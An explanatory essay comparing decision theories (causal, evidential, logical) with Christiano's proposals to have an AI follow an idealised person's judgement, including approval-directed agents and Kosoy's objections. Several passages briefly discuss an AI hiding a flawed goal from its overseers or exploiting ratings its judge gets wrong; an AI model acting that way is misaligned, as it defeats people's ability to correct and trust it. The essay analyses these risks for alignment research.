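# Does an AI need a decision theory, or is following an idealised human's judgement enough?

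## What a decision theory is and what it means to specify an AI's goal

A decision theory is a rule for choosing an action, given beliefs about the world and a measure of how good outcomes are. Philosophers have disagreed since at least 1969 about which rule is correct, mostly over hypothetical cases in which someone predicts a choice before it is made. The disagreement began to spread to people working on AI safety in about 2009. An AI that acts on its own needs some way to choose actions based on its beliefs and values, and a very capable AI with a bad rule could do a lot of damage.

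Some of these researchers hold that nobody can safely give such a system a goal before knowing the correct decision theory. Others, most notably the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, think the theory can wait. In their view, designers could tell the AI to do what a person would judge best after idealised reflection, an imagined process in which that person thinks for as long as needed with good information and tools. The dispute is about whether anybody would still need a theory of how to decide if an AI could work out what a wise version of a person would decide.

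That depends on what a decision theory supplies that good values and accurate beliefs don't.

### Expected utility and the gap in it

The main theories are all based on expected utility. Utility is a number that stands for how much someone prefers an outcome, and it is not the same as money. *Decision Theory FAQ*, by Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 (2013), gives the example of someone with no money who must choose between a certain $1 million and a 50% chance of $3 million. The gamble is worth more in dollars on average ($1.5 million), but the first million would change this person's life more than the next two. Suppose that having nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 1,000 and $3 million has a utility of 1,500. The gamble then has an expected utility of 750, half of 1,500, so the certain million is the better choice.

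The expected utility of an action is an average of this kind. List the possible outcomes, multiply the utility of each by its probability if one performs the action, and add up:

EU(a) = P(o₁ if a) × U(o₁) + P(o₂ if a) × U(o₂) + …

The words "if a" matter because the probability of an outcome can depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. His mistake is to treat the chance of passing as fixed when studying raises it. He needs the probability of passing if he studies and the probability of passing if he doesn't.

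With exams, everybody knows roughly how to work out what would happen if they took an action a. In general, it is much less clear what "if a" means. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies how to make advanced AI safe, explains the difficulty using a deterministic computer program. The program will select exactly one action. To evaluate the others, it has to consider a world in which it does something that it does not in fact do, even though it is a deterministic part of that world. The program's utilities and its beliefs about the actual world do not settle how much else should differ in that imagined world, so "maximise the expected utility of doing a" is an incomplete instruction until someone specifies what doing a changes.

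Both camps accept this. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay from Christiano's blog on AI control, points out the same gap in the formula and then argues that people can leave an AI to fill it. The two sides disagree about who has to fill the gap, and when.

There are two traditional ways to do it. An agent following evidential decision theory chooses the action whose expected outcome is best given that the agent takes it. An agent following causal decision theory chooses the action that causes the best expected outcome. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the difference with a woman who may pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we might guess that she had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. But if we ask what would have happened had she taken the $1 instead of the $100,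 with everything else about her situation the same, she would have been poorer. Evidential decision theory uses the first kind of reasoning, which treats the act as evidence about the rest of the situation. Causal decision theory uses the second, which supposes a different act and changes only what that act causes.

The two also require different kinds of data. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that someone can estimate the evidential numbers by observing what similar agents did when they faced the same choice and how they fared. The causal numbers require experiments, or at least knowledge of what causes what.

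The two theories usually give the same answer. They agree when an action is correlated with good or bad outcomes only because it causes them, as with studying and passing an exam.

### Newcomb's problem

They give different answers about what an agent should do in a case that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. The agent can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box. The open box holds $1,000, which she can see, and the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right in 99% of such cases has already put the million in the closed box if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The agent's choice can't change what is in the box now.

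| | Closed box is full | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Treat dollars as utility for simplicity. On the evidential count, taking one box is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it and filled the box:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

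Taking one box has a far higher expected payoff. With these sums, the payoff is higher whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, barely better than a coin flip.

Under causal decision theory, the contents of the closed box are already fixed, so the agent's choice cannot change the probability p that it is full. Taking only the closed box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whether the closed box is full or empty.

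Like the student's argument, this one claims that one option is better whichever way things turn out. Philosophers call this dominance reasoning, and as Muehlhauser and crazy88 note, it is uncontroversial only when the state of the world doesn't depend on the act. It failed for the student because passing depends on studying. The agent's choice has no causal effect on what is in the closed box, but someone who learns what she chose can infer the content with 99% confidence. The two theories disagree about which of these facts should enter the calculation. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) finds the same problem in a framework that takes the probabilities for each action as an input, since it is not clear which probabilities to use in Newcomb's problem.

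The obvious argument for taking one box is that people who do so leave as millionaires, while people who take both almost never do. Defenders of causal decision theory admit this but reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that each of those millionaires would have left with another $1,000 by taking both boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can agree that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should train herself beforehand to take one box, while denying that taking one box is rational when she actually chooses. This position is consistent, but it has the odd result that a rational person would prepare herself to act irrationally.

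Evidential decision theory has a problem case of its own. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An agent who enjoys smoking a little, but cares much more about staying alive, is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so on the standard evidential reasoning she abstains, giving up a pleasure even though abstaining can't remove the lesion. Some philosophers have revised the theory so that she smokes, but Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the same revisions make her take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

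Logical decision theories, a family that includes timeless, updateless and functional decision theory, are meant to give the good result in both cases. The agent treats her choice as settling what her decision procedure outputs wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work and one displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, though neither affects the other. The predictor has in effect run the agent's reasoning in advance. When she imagines taking both boxes, she must also imagine the predictor foreseeing this and leaving the closed box empty, so she takes one box. But the lesion doesn't model her reasoning, so she smokes. In the updateless version, the agent should also choose a whole policy, meaning a plan for what to do after each possible observation, before taking any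 observation into account.

Such a theory is hard to apply because an agent who follows it has to ask what the world would be like if a fixed calculation had come out differently. This is a bit like asking what else would be true if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Causal reasoning has a well-developed method for working out which facts change when one of them does, but logical reasoning has nothing comparable, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this lack perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Their equation assumes that the agent already knows what depends on what, and they can't yet say how the agent would work this out.

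So none of the three is complete enough for an engineer to simply install, and philosophers have not agreed on which is right. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment holds that Newcomb cases support causal decision theory, that other examples support evidential decision theory, and that getting every case right takes a new account. *When to take one box, when to take two* offered an analysis of Nozick's puzzle as recently as August 2026.

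The predictor is one example of a wider class of problems. A Newcomb-like problem is any choice in which something in the world depends on a prediction or copy of the chooser, so that the theories disagree. Two people who think alike face one if they must each decide, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate. Such problems are less unusual for software than for humans, because people can copy a program or read its code. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an AI whose programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them, far above the 50.05% that was enough to make the theories disagree about the boxes.

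### Three ways to use an idealised person

The designers of an AI may not want to take a side in these disputes. They may not want to write down a list of human values either, since any list they can think of will probably leave something out. They could instead use indirect normativity, which means specifying an AI's goal by reference to what some process would conclude. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* says the standard example is an appeal to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

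People use "do what an idealised person would want" to mean at least three different proposals. An example from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) helps to separate them. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A. A helper who knows where the diamond is can give Fred the box he asked for or the box he would ask for if he knew what the helper knows.

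The helper could imitate Fred by doing what Fred would do in its place. If it imitates Fred as he is now, it picks box A and gets nothing. If it imitates an idealised Fred who has learned the facts, it picks box B. Either way, the helper reproduces a decision, along with the knowledge and habits of thought behind it.

The AI could instead do what Fred would approve or advise. Fred compares the options "hand over box A" and "hand over box B" and says which he rates higher, without imagining himself acting. If he is well informed, he again picks box B. In more ordinary cases, following his approval or advice can differ from imitating him, because people can often recognise a good move they would never have come up with, and may advise someone stronger or faster to do what they could not do themselves.

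The last possibility is to have Fred write down a utility function, a score for every way the world could turn out, and let the helper maximise it. Fred might give high scores to worlds in which he has the diamond. He doesn't have to know anything about boxes, because the helper uses its own beliefs to find the diamond and its own decision method to choose what to do.

With a well-informed Fred, all three lead to box B, which is probably why people switch between them so easily. Yudkowsky imagines asking an extrapolated Fred what the code of a safe AI should look like, which is a request for advice. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes the same proposal as a way to generate the AI's utility function.

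But put Newcomb's boxes in front of the AI and the differences start to matter. An AI that imitates an idealised person takes as many boxes as that person would take. It inherits the person's way of choosing even if nobody, the person included, could state the theory behind it. An AI that follows the person's advice gets a verdict on the act of taking one box, and the person had to settle somehow what that act would change in order to give the verdict. (An AI that picks actions in order to earn a high rating still has to reason from its action to the rating, so its own theory may come back in at that point.)

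The trouble is most obvious with the utility function. In Newcomb's problem, the idealised person could reflect for a thousand years and correctly report that $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000, which is better than $1,000, which is better than nothing. Everyone in the dispute over the problem already agrees on that ranking. The AI still has to assign a probability to the closed box being full if it takes one box, and a ranking of worlds can't determine whether it should use the evidential probability or the causal one. This is why it matters that Christiano's version has the person score possible actions instead of possible worlds, which changes the question from what is good to what to do.

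### Where the question came from

In a 2004 essay, Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should at first carry out humankind's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, where those wishes agree. The essay was about what goal an AI should have, and according to the LessWrong Wiki, Yudkowsky considered it obsolete almost immediately. Work on how an AI should choose came later, much of it on LessWrong, the discussion forum that grew up around his writing. Soares and Fallenstein trace updateless decision theory to a 2009 proposal by Wei Dai, and one of its two main ideas to Yudkowsky's 2010 work and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

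The two lines of thought met when people tried to specify an indirect goal precisely. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) gives what Christiano believed was the first exact specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide audience. Its thirteenth chapter lists the design choices that remain for someone who wants to give an AI its values. It lists decision theory separately from goal content, epistemology (how the AI forms beliefs) and ratification (whether people check its plans before it acts). This separation implies that a designer who has settled the goal must still choose a decision theory, and someone in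 Christiano's camp would question that. But Bostrom also leaves room for the indirect route. The designers could point the AI to whichever decision theory they would have wanted it to use had they thought about it long and hard, and leave the AI to work out which one that is. In the meantime it would have to run on a simpler, provisional theory that somebody had chosen.

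## The case that an idealised person's judgement is enough

Bostrom's indirect route still requires somebody to choose a provisional decision theory for the AI to use while it works out a better one. Christiano thinks designers may be able to avoid even that choice. His 2012 proposal does not fill the gap in the expected utility formula, and understanding why makes his later idea of scoring actions easier to follow.

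### A goal defined by a simulated person

Christiano published the proposal on his blog, Ordinary Ideas, on 21 April 2012. He wanted a goal precise enough to state mathematically, so that nobody would have to trust the AI's interpretation of a word like "good" or "happy".

The construction starts with a person. An AI that works only with mathematical statements can't use the person's name, so it needs a function that takes whatever the person might see and hear and returns whatever they would then say and do. The designers could try to write that function by hand, but this would take far more neuroscience than anyone knows. They could instead record a lot of the person's behaviour and have the AI find the program that best accounts for the recordings. That is less work, but two programs might both match everything in the recordings and still predict different behaviour in a new situation.

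Next, the designers describe, again in mathematics, a virtual environment in which the simulated person can think for an extremely long time. Christiano wants the person to deliberate until their conclusions have more or less stopped changing. The person then types a formal description of a utility function into a terminal in the environment, and the AI's goal is to maximise whatever function they typed.

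The AI can't run this simulation to find out what its goal is, because the computation is far too long. But it can still have beliefs about the result, just as someone can know that the product of two enormous even numbers is even without multiplying them. Researchers use the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about the answer to a calculation that one hasn't done. The AI might have no idea how many people the simulated person would want to live in the far future, but still be almost certain that they wouldn't want everybody alive today to starve. Its guesses should get better as it learns more about people.

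One advantage of following an idealised person's judgement is that the designers don't need a theory of which human choices are mistakes. The main alternative is to infer what people value from what they do, which requires separating the choices that express their values from the errors. Christiano illustrates the difficulty with a committee. Real committees often fail to find the compromise that would suit their members best, so one can't infer that compromise from their decisions. One could only find it by working out what the members would agree on if they kept talking, which means predicting a process of reflection anyway.

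So suppose all of this works, and the AI has a good estimate of the utility function. It still has to pick an action. If U(w) is the utility of a world w, the AI is looking for the action a with the highest value of

E[U(w) | do(a)]

where E stands for the expected value and "do(a)" means "supposing the AI does a". The simulated person supplied U, but not a meaning for "do(a)" or the probabilities of the different worlds.

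An AI that takes only its utility function from an idealised person can act against that person's conclusions about how to make decisions. Suppose the person becomes convinced that one should take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, and then writes an honest utility function in which more money is better. An AI that maximises this function using causal decision theory will still take both boxes.

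The person could get around this by being less honest about outcomes and writing a utility function that gives a high score to any world in which the AI took one box, whatever the box contained. Even the causal AI would then take one box. Under every decision theory, taking one box results in a world in which the AI took one box, so the theories all recommend the same choice. Christiano's next proposal in effect uses this trick as its standard procedure.

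### Scoring actions instead of worlds

In *Indirect decision theory*, the essay on Arbital, Christiano puts two definitions next to each other:

- U(w) is how good the person would judge the world w to be after idealised reflection.
- U′(a) is how good the person would judge the action a to be after idealised reflection.

He then has the AI take the action with the highest E[U′(a)], its best estimate of the score that the person would give.

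The "do" has disappeared from the formula, and with it the supposing that the theories disagree about. The AI now asks only what score an action has. That score is the same number whether or not the AI goes on to take the action, just as 17 × 23 is 391 whether or not anybody writes it down. (This needs one qualification. An AI might treat its own choice as evidence about what the judge would conclude, a complication that the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld has analysed.)

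The judge now has to work out what would follow if the AI took one box, as part of the idealised reflection. The judge might use causal decision theory, evidential decision theory, or a theory that nobody has thought of yet. Christiano also leaves the judge to decide, during the reflection, how probable different worlds are to begin with.

He admits that this feels like "a bit of a cheat", and it does look as if he has only moved the problem out of sight. He answers by separating two difficulties. Any capable AI has to work out what its actions would lead to, and no change of definition makes that easier. But designers also run a philosophical risk, because they might commit the AI to a wrong reading of "do(a)". He claims to avoid only this risk. A client can tell a lawyer to file whatever an honest expert would think best without knowing any law, but someone still has to know it.

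The argument is most convincing for someone who already accepts U, because that person already trusts idealised reflection to judge how good an entire world is. Worlds are large and complicated, and Christiano thinks people might have to reflect for so long to judge one properly that they became very different from who they are now. Actions are more familiar to people than whole worlds. And if a program can estimate E[U(w) | do(a)], however that is defined, it can probably estimate E[U′(a)] about as well.

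But judging an action requires some idea of its consequences, so the judge may have to understand some very subtle ones. Christiano replies that the judge only needs to be as wise as the AI. Suppose a drug would cure a disease through a mechanism that the AI can't foresee. A much wiser judge would give the drug a high score, but the AI couldn't anticipate that score, so the score wouldn't affect what the AI does. An AI that maximised U would miss the drug for the same reason.

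Requiring the judge to be "as wise as the AI" is still a lot to ask if the AI is very capable. Suppose instead that the AI can tell that the drug will cause birth defects in forty years, but the judge would fail to notice this even after reflection. The judge would give handing out the drug a high score, and the AI, knowing this, would hand it out. With U, the person would score the resulting world, including the birth defects, so the AI would avoid it. Scoring actions instead of worlds therefore has a drawback whenever the AI understands more than the judge does.

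Christiano also replies that people should demand much more from a process they would trust with the whole future than from one that works out the effects of an action today. This reply is fair when the judge is the idealised person with almost unlimited time, but it doesn't help much with the more limited judges that anyone could use in practice.

### Approval-directed agents

Christiano uses a more ordinary judge in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, which describes a human called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur is again maximising E[U′(a)], but Hugh might think for a few hours, whereas the person in the 2012 proposal deliberates for ages in an artificial world.

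Christiano had good reason to scale down. He calls the reflection in his earlier proposal "truly outlandish" and worries that someone who thought for that long might stop caring about the real world, or might become convinced, correctly, that they were living in a simulation. Either is much less likely if the person thinks for only a few hours.

The drawback is that Arthur's decisions can be no better than those the weaker of Arthur and Hugh could make. In chess, for example, Arthur should play good moves, but it plays the moves Hugh would think are good. This raises the question of why Hugh wouldn't just do things himself.

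An AI, Arthur, that follows its estimates of how a person, Hugh, would rate its choices need not be limited by Hugh's own ability, mostly because the ratings are hypothetical. Any number of Arthurs can estimate what Hugh would have said without consulting him. The hypothetical Hugh can spend longer on a decision than would be worthwhile in reality, with powerful computers, assistants and hindsight. He can also rate much smaller choices than chess moves, such as which line of play to examine next. If he rates every such choice and Arthur makes billions of them, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh.

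Arthur can also help improve the overseer. It could advise Hugh on how to define a better one, or oversee its own more capable successor. Christiano expects that repeating this process would lead to the same result as full idealised reflection, as long as the early overseers approve of scaling up and can recognise real improvements. If so, the judge's understanding would grow along with the AI's, and the AI in the drug example would not get so far ahead of its judge. But that is a prediction about how overseers would behave, and a subtle enough side effect is the sort of thing an early overseer would miss.

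How programmers would implement this depends on the kind of AI they have. If it can answer questions in ordinary language and attach probabilities to its answers, they can ask it how Hugh would rate each action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to consider the action. They can get a better judge by rewording the question. If the AI handles only exact mathematical statements, they need something like the 2012 definition.

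Christiano is less comfortable with a system that learns from examples of ratings Hugh has entered. Arthur then predicts a rating that Hugh may really enter later, and what Hugh does later depends partly on what Arthur does now. This weakens the argument for dropping "do(a)", which relied on the score being the same whatever Arthur did.

He also thinks that mistakes in an approval-directed system would do less harm. If Hugh were feeling apathetic and rated everything superficially, Arthur would behave half-heartedly, and people would soon notice. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the problem from the people who might fix it.

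Hugh is not going to settle Newcomb's problem in an afternoon, so his rating would express whatever view he happened to hold that day. Christiano can accept this because Hugh doesn't need a view about any particular case until it comes up, and Hugh can later approve a change to the way Arthur decides. But there is still a trade-off, because a short reflection is predictable and sane but probably won't resolve decision theory, while one long enough to resolve it might change the person in ways that nobody would endorse.

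### An undecided judge in Newcomb's problem

The AI will usually be unsure what the judge would conclude, whichever judge the designers pick. Christiano expects it to "behave sensibly in light of its uncertainty". Newcomb's problem is a good test case for what that involves.

We can score each option in millions of dollars, so that the $1,000,000 counts as 1 and the $1,000 as 0.001. If the judge's reflection ends in evidential decision theory, the scores are the expected payoffs from Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor. If it ends in causal decision theory, the scores depend on the probability p that the closed box is full, but taking both boxes scores 0.001 higher whatever p is. In this example, the AI gives a probability of 0.7 that the judge's reflection ends in evidential decision theory and 0.3 that it ends in causal decision theory.

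| Where the judge ends up | AI's probability | Score for one box | Score for both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential decision theory | 0.7 | 0.990 | 0.011 |
| Causal decision theory | 0.3 | p | p + 0.001 |

The expected lead of one box over both boxes is

0.7 × (0.990 − 0.011) + 0.3 × (−0.001) = 0.6853 − 0.0003 = 0.685

So the AI takes one box, and it isn't close. It would do so even if it thought the evidential ending very unlikely. If c is the probability of that ending, one box wins whenever

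c × 0.979 > (1 − c) × 0.001

which is true for any c above about 0.1%. An AI that was 99.8% sure that the judge would end up endorsing causal decision theory would still take one box. A judge who ended up with a logical decision theory would score the boxes about as the evidential judge does, so any probability of that ending adds to the lead.

A defender of causal decision theory shouldn't accept that this is sensible insurance, in which the AI gives up 0.001 if the causal judge is right and gains 0.979 if the evidential judge is right. Both judges agree about how much money there is in every possible situation. The 0.979 comes from treating the choice as evidence about what the predictor did, and on the causal view that evidence has no bearing on what to choose. The AI has added a number that one judge considers irrelevant to a number that the other considers irrelevant, and acted on the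 total.

The AI could instead follow whichever theory the judge is most likely to adopt. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, this gives the same answer as averaging. If the probabilities are reversed, the most likely judge says to take both boxes, while averaging still favours taking one box, by about 0.293. So "maximise the expected score" is a substantive rule for choosing when one is unsure which decision theory is right, and the designers have included it without arguing for it.

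The result also depends on how the judges use the scale. Suppose the causal judge gives 1 to taking both boxes, as the correct answer, and 0 to taking one, while the evidential judge still scores in dollars. The threshold for taking one box then rises from 0.1% to about 50.5%. If both judges give 1 to the right answer and 0 to the wrong one, the threshold is exactly 50%, and averaging is the same as following the more likely theory. The definition of U′ doesn't specify which scale the judge should use.

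Christiano recognises that the rating scale matters, though his example isn't about decision theory. In the Arbital essay on approval, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives, which is a terrible policy for someone who wants to live.

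Christiano suggests two remedies and would probably use both. Hugh could rate the outcomes by how much they matter. If a safe crossing gets 1, staying put gets 0.995 and a collapse gets 0, staying put beats driving, which has an expected rating of 0.99. Or Hugh could rate the action by what Arthur knew when it acted, and rate crossing highly only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe.

Rating outcomes by how much they matter works for the bridge because everyone agrees on what a collapse is and how bad it would be. It doesn't work for Newcomb's problem, where the judges already agree about the outcomes but disagree about which probabilities to assign them.

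Rating by what the AI knew is more promising. Someone could ask the causal judge what an AI should have done if it didn't yet know which theory the judge would adopt. The judge might approve of hedging, or might say that any AI should have taken both boxes, however unsure it was. Either way, the judge decides, as Christiano wants. But the AI doesn't know this answer either, so it has to average over the possible answers, which means using the same rule that nobody argued for, one level up.

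Someone on Christiano's side could reply that the AI is uncertain about a single number, the score that the judge would give, rather than weighing theories, and that taking an expected value is the ordinary way to handle uncertainty about a number. That is a reasonable description of the calculation, but a theory of choice should settle whether it is the right one to act on when the uncertainty is about how one ought to choose. Christiano's AI therefore probably still needs some commitment about how to choose, though a much weaker one than "use causal decision theory" or "use evidential decision theory".

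### Goals that cost too much to evaluate

The worked example assumes that the AI can reasonably estimate what the judge would say. In 2016 Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, argued against Christiano that this may be impossible for the 2012 proposal. She thought that no one could feasibly build an AI to pursue a goal that takes so much computation to evaluate.

Kosoy agreed that an agent can in principle use logical uncertainty to reason about a utility function it can't compute. The difficulty is how the agent gets the ability to estimate that function. She was developing a theory of what she called optimal predictors, which are estimators as accurate as any efficient algorithm could be. In her theory every function has one, but the predictor generally needs built-in extra information, and producing that information can take as much computation as computing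 the function itself. So an AI whose goal takes an absurd amount of computation to evaluate might be physically possible, but nobody would ever have enough computing power to build it. A faster AI wouldn't help, because whoever builds it has to do that computation first.

Some functions avoid this problem. Kosoy's main example was those for which one can produce random questions together with their answers with little computation. Programmers can train a system to estimate such a function in the usual way, by showing it many solved examples. The 2012 goal comes with no solved examples, because somebody would have to run the simulation to the end to get even one.

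Christiano said he now imagined the simulated person scoring actions, so that nobody had to decide in advance what kind of thing a utility function is. Kosoy answered that this didn't affect her objection. She seems to be right, because although replacing U with U′ changes what the person types into the terminal, the AI still has to guess the output of a computation that nobody can run.

His main reply was that people do this already. A person can adopt an abstract goal they have no hope of calculating and pursue it quite effectively, while staying alive and acquiring resources as competently as anyone else. If human brains can do it, computational complexity can't make it impossible.

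Kosoy denied that people can judge how likely statements are to be true in general. People have hunches about which mathematical statements are true, but they developed those hunches on statements that somebody managed to prove or refute. She concluded that we can judge the likelihood of a statement only if it has a fairly short proof or refutation. Hunches trained in this way would be very poor for an arbitrary statement. Predicting what someone would conclude after a million years in a virtual room might be much more like judging an arbitrary statement.

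Christiano conceded that an optimal predictor for such a goal was almost certainly out of reach and that no obvious method would train a system to estimate it, which was why he was pessimistic about such abstract goals. But he didn't think the AI had to be optimal. Even if no short proof could constrain the result of an elaborate process of reflection, a person could still try their best to do what the process would recommend, and he thought that would be good enough. The AI would need to be really efficient only at short-term tasks that are useful for almost any goal, such as gathering resources.

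This reply is plausible, but a lot depends on which parts of the goal the AI gets right. An AI that is excellent at gathering resources but has only vague ideas about what the judge wants could be very dangerous. It would be much safer if its few confident beliefs about the judge included the important ones, such as that the judge would object to people getting hurt in the process. People usually manage this because they already have ordinary human concerns when they adopt the abstract goal. Their example shows that a mind can pursue an abstract goal safely, but not how to train one that starts from the abstract goal alone, and Christiano conceded that a purely symbolic definition of someone's preferences is no good for training.

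Christiano did not think Kosoy's own approach avoided the difficulty. She wanted the AI to observe a person and find the utility function that best explains them as an intelligent agent, after practising on simulated agents whose utility functions the programmers knew. Christiano objected that the simulated agents would have to be as sophisticated as humans acting in the real world, and he expected people to build powerful AI before they could simulate such agents. He also pointed out that even when an AI knows a utility function exactly, it may be unable to apply it. Suppose someone strongly dislikes text that contains a hidden coded message. A well-hidden message looks the same as random noise, so the AI may be unable to tell which texts the person would dislike.

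By then he thought that this way of defining goals should be at best a fallback if nothing with more direct feedback worked. Approval-directed agents are easier to defend here because Hugh exists, so the programmers can sometimes check predictions about him, which nobody could do for the person in the 2012 simulation. When Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after a few hours' thought, they can sometimes give Hugh those hours and compare his answer with the prediction.

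### What happens inside the AI

For most of the Arbital essay on decision theory, Christiano writes as if the AI goes through its possible actions one at a time, estimates a score for each and takes the best. In what he calls a final wrinkle, he doubts that a superintelligent system would work like that. It would have far too many actions to consider, and it would also have to choose what to think about and for how long. The judge's scores for outward actions don't obviously cover those choices.

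A system that maximises U(w) might have an advantage, because every part of it can work towards a better world and engineers can check each new part against that aim. It isn't clear that they could organise a system around E[U′(a)] in the same way. A better understanding of decision theory might also explain how a collection of rules of thumb and smaller goal-seeking parts adds up to a system that pursues a goal as a whole. Christiano considers this the best reason to study decision theory today, but he calls the case for studying it "weaker and more subtle than is often assumed". He isn't yet convinced that people need to work on the subject themselves rather than leave it to an AI.

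Christiano's tentative answer in the Arbital essay on approval is to use approval to guide Arthur's internal calculations too. Arthur might perform a calculation because it expects the result to make its predictions of Hugh's ratings more accurate, in which case accuracy would be a small goal of its own. It could instead perform the calculation because Hugh would rate doing so highly. Christiano argues that if Hugh's judgements are coherent, a series of steps he approves of should add up to behaviour he approves of.

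An agent whose every step has Hugh's approval might even be safer than one that searches for actions he would rate highly. Hugh will sometimes give a high rating to a bad action because he doesn't understand it, and an agent that searches for high ratings may find and take those actions. An agent that has his approval at every step has no reason to look for his errors.

A program can't check whether Hugh would approve of every step it takes, because the check itself requires steps such as moving numbers around in memory. At the lowest level, the machine just runs the next instruction. Christiano points out that the same is true of a goal-directed system, in which programmers also chose the lowest-level steps in the hope that they would serve the goal.

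A practical worry is that examples of one thing leading to another are much easier to find than examples of a person approving of something. But he also gives a case from his own programming where using approval seemed easier. He had written a function that used a simple rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation, and the rule didn't work very well. He could have labelled some examples with the method he would have picked and trained a model to predict his choice.

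That is very different from an intelligent agent with no goals anywhere inside it. Christiano says that whether anyone can realistically build such an agent is probably the most important question to follow up, and he guesses that the answer depends on how AI develops. If a capable system has to contain parts that pursue their own goals, each part will choose its actions by some rule, and the designers will have settled on that rule, knowingly or not, before any judge could reflect on it.

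## The case for settling on a decision theory first

If designers have to build into an AI some rule for making choices before any judge can reflect on that rule, it would help them to know which rules are good. Yudkowsky and the researchers at MIRI went further and thought that people should understand what makes a decision good before anyone builds a very powerful AI, and that leaving the AI to find out would be dangerous.

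In an early discussion on LessWrong, someone defending decision theory research said that an AI with a bad decision theory might work well enough, but that people shouldn't trust an AI with a lot of power unless its decision theory was correct. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, take a similar view. They think causal reasoning seems powerful enough to support a smarter-than-human AI, but that such an AI could systematically act in undesirable ways, even if it was otherwise aligned with human interests.

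### A capable AI with a flawed theory

An incompetent AI will probably do badly in tests, so its makers will fix it or give up on it. But an AI with a flawed decision theory might pass every test, because the main theories agree about most choices. It would go wrong in the rarer cases where the theories disagree, which somebody could create on purpose.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI that has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher with a copy of its code can predict its actions perfectly. The researcher also has a computer virus that would cost both of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if the AI is going to pay. Once the virus is out, an AI that follows causal decision theory will pay the $100 million to avoid the larger loss. The researcher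 foresees this and releases the virus. An AI that would refuse to pay loses nothing, because the researcher doesn't release the virus.

An AI that follows evidential decision theory can lose the same amount without any virus. Suppose it has invested in a company and believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal there, which would cost the AI $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the AI would pay $100 million if asked in a letter. The researcher sends the letter only if either there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The letter explains all this.

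When the letter arrives, paying is excellent news, since it means there is no scandal. The AI expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so it pays. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. We can work out what each kind of AI should expect to lose before any letter arrives:

- An AI that would pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- An AI that would refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

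Both AIs want to keep their money, and both have accurate beliefs about the researcher. They differ only in how they choose.

### Leaving the problem to the AI

The obvious reply is that a very intelligent AI would notice these problems and fix them. Yudkowsky objected to a similar idea in about 2010, before Christiano made his proposal. Another LessWrong user had said that self-modification was no longer a high priority for them, because they now thought of an AI as something that takes a single action. They expected this to keep the AI's goals stable more or less automatically. Yudkowsky replied that they were ignoring a problem they admitted they didn't understand and hoping the AI would handle it, but had not described an algorithm that would or explained why it would.

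This complaint applies only partly to Christiano. He describes how the AI would estimate the judge's score but not how the judge would get the right answer, and he considers it an advantage that he doesn't have to.

In the MIRI agenda, Soares and Fallenstein argue more carefully that some problems can be left to AI. For example, an AI with poor vision has a reason to improve it, because seeing well helps with almost any goal, and a good automated engineer could do the work even if its own vision was poor. But they think it is much riskier to delegate a task before people understand exactly what the task is. Someone who knows probability theory can ask an AI for better approximations to ideal probabilistic reasoning, but someone who had never heard of it could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would have no standard for judging the answer. On this view,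 "find the right way to make decisions" is still a request like that one.

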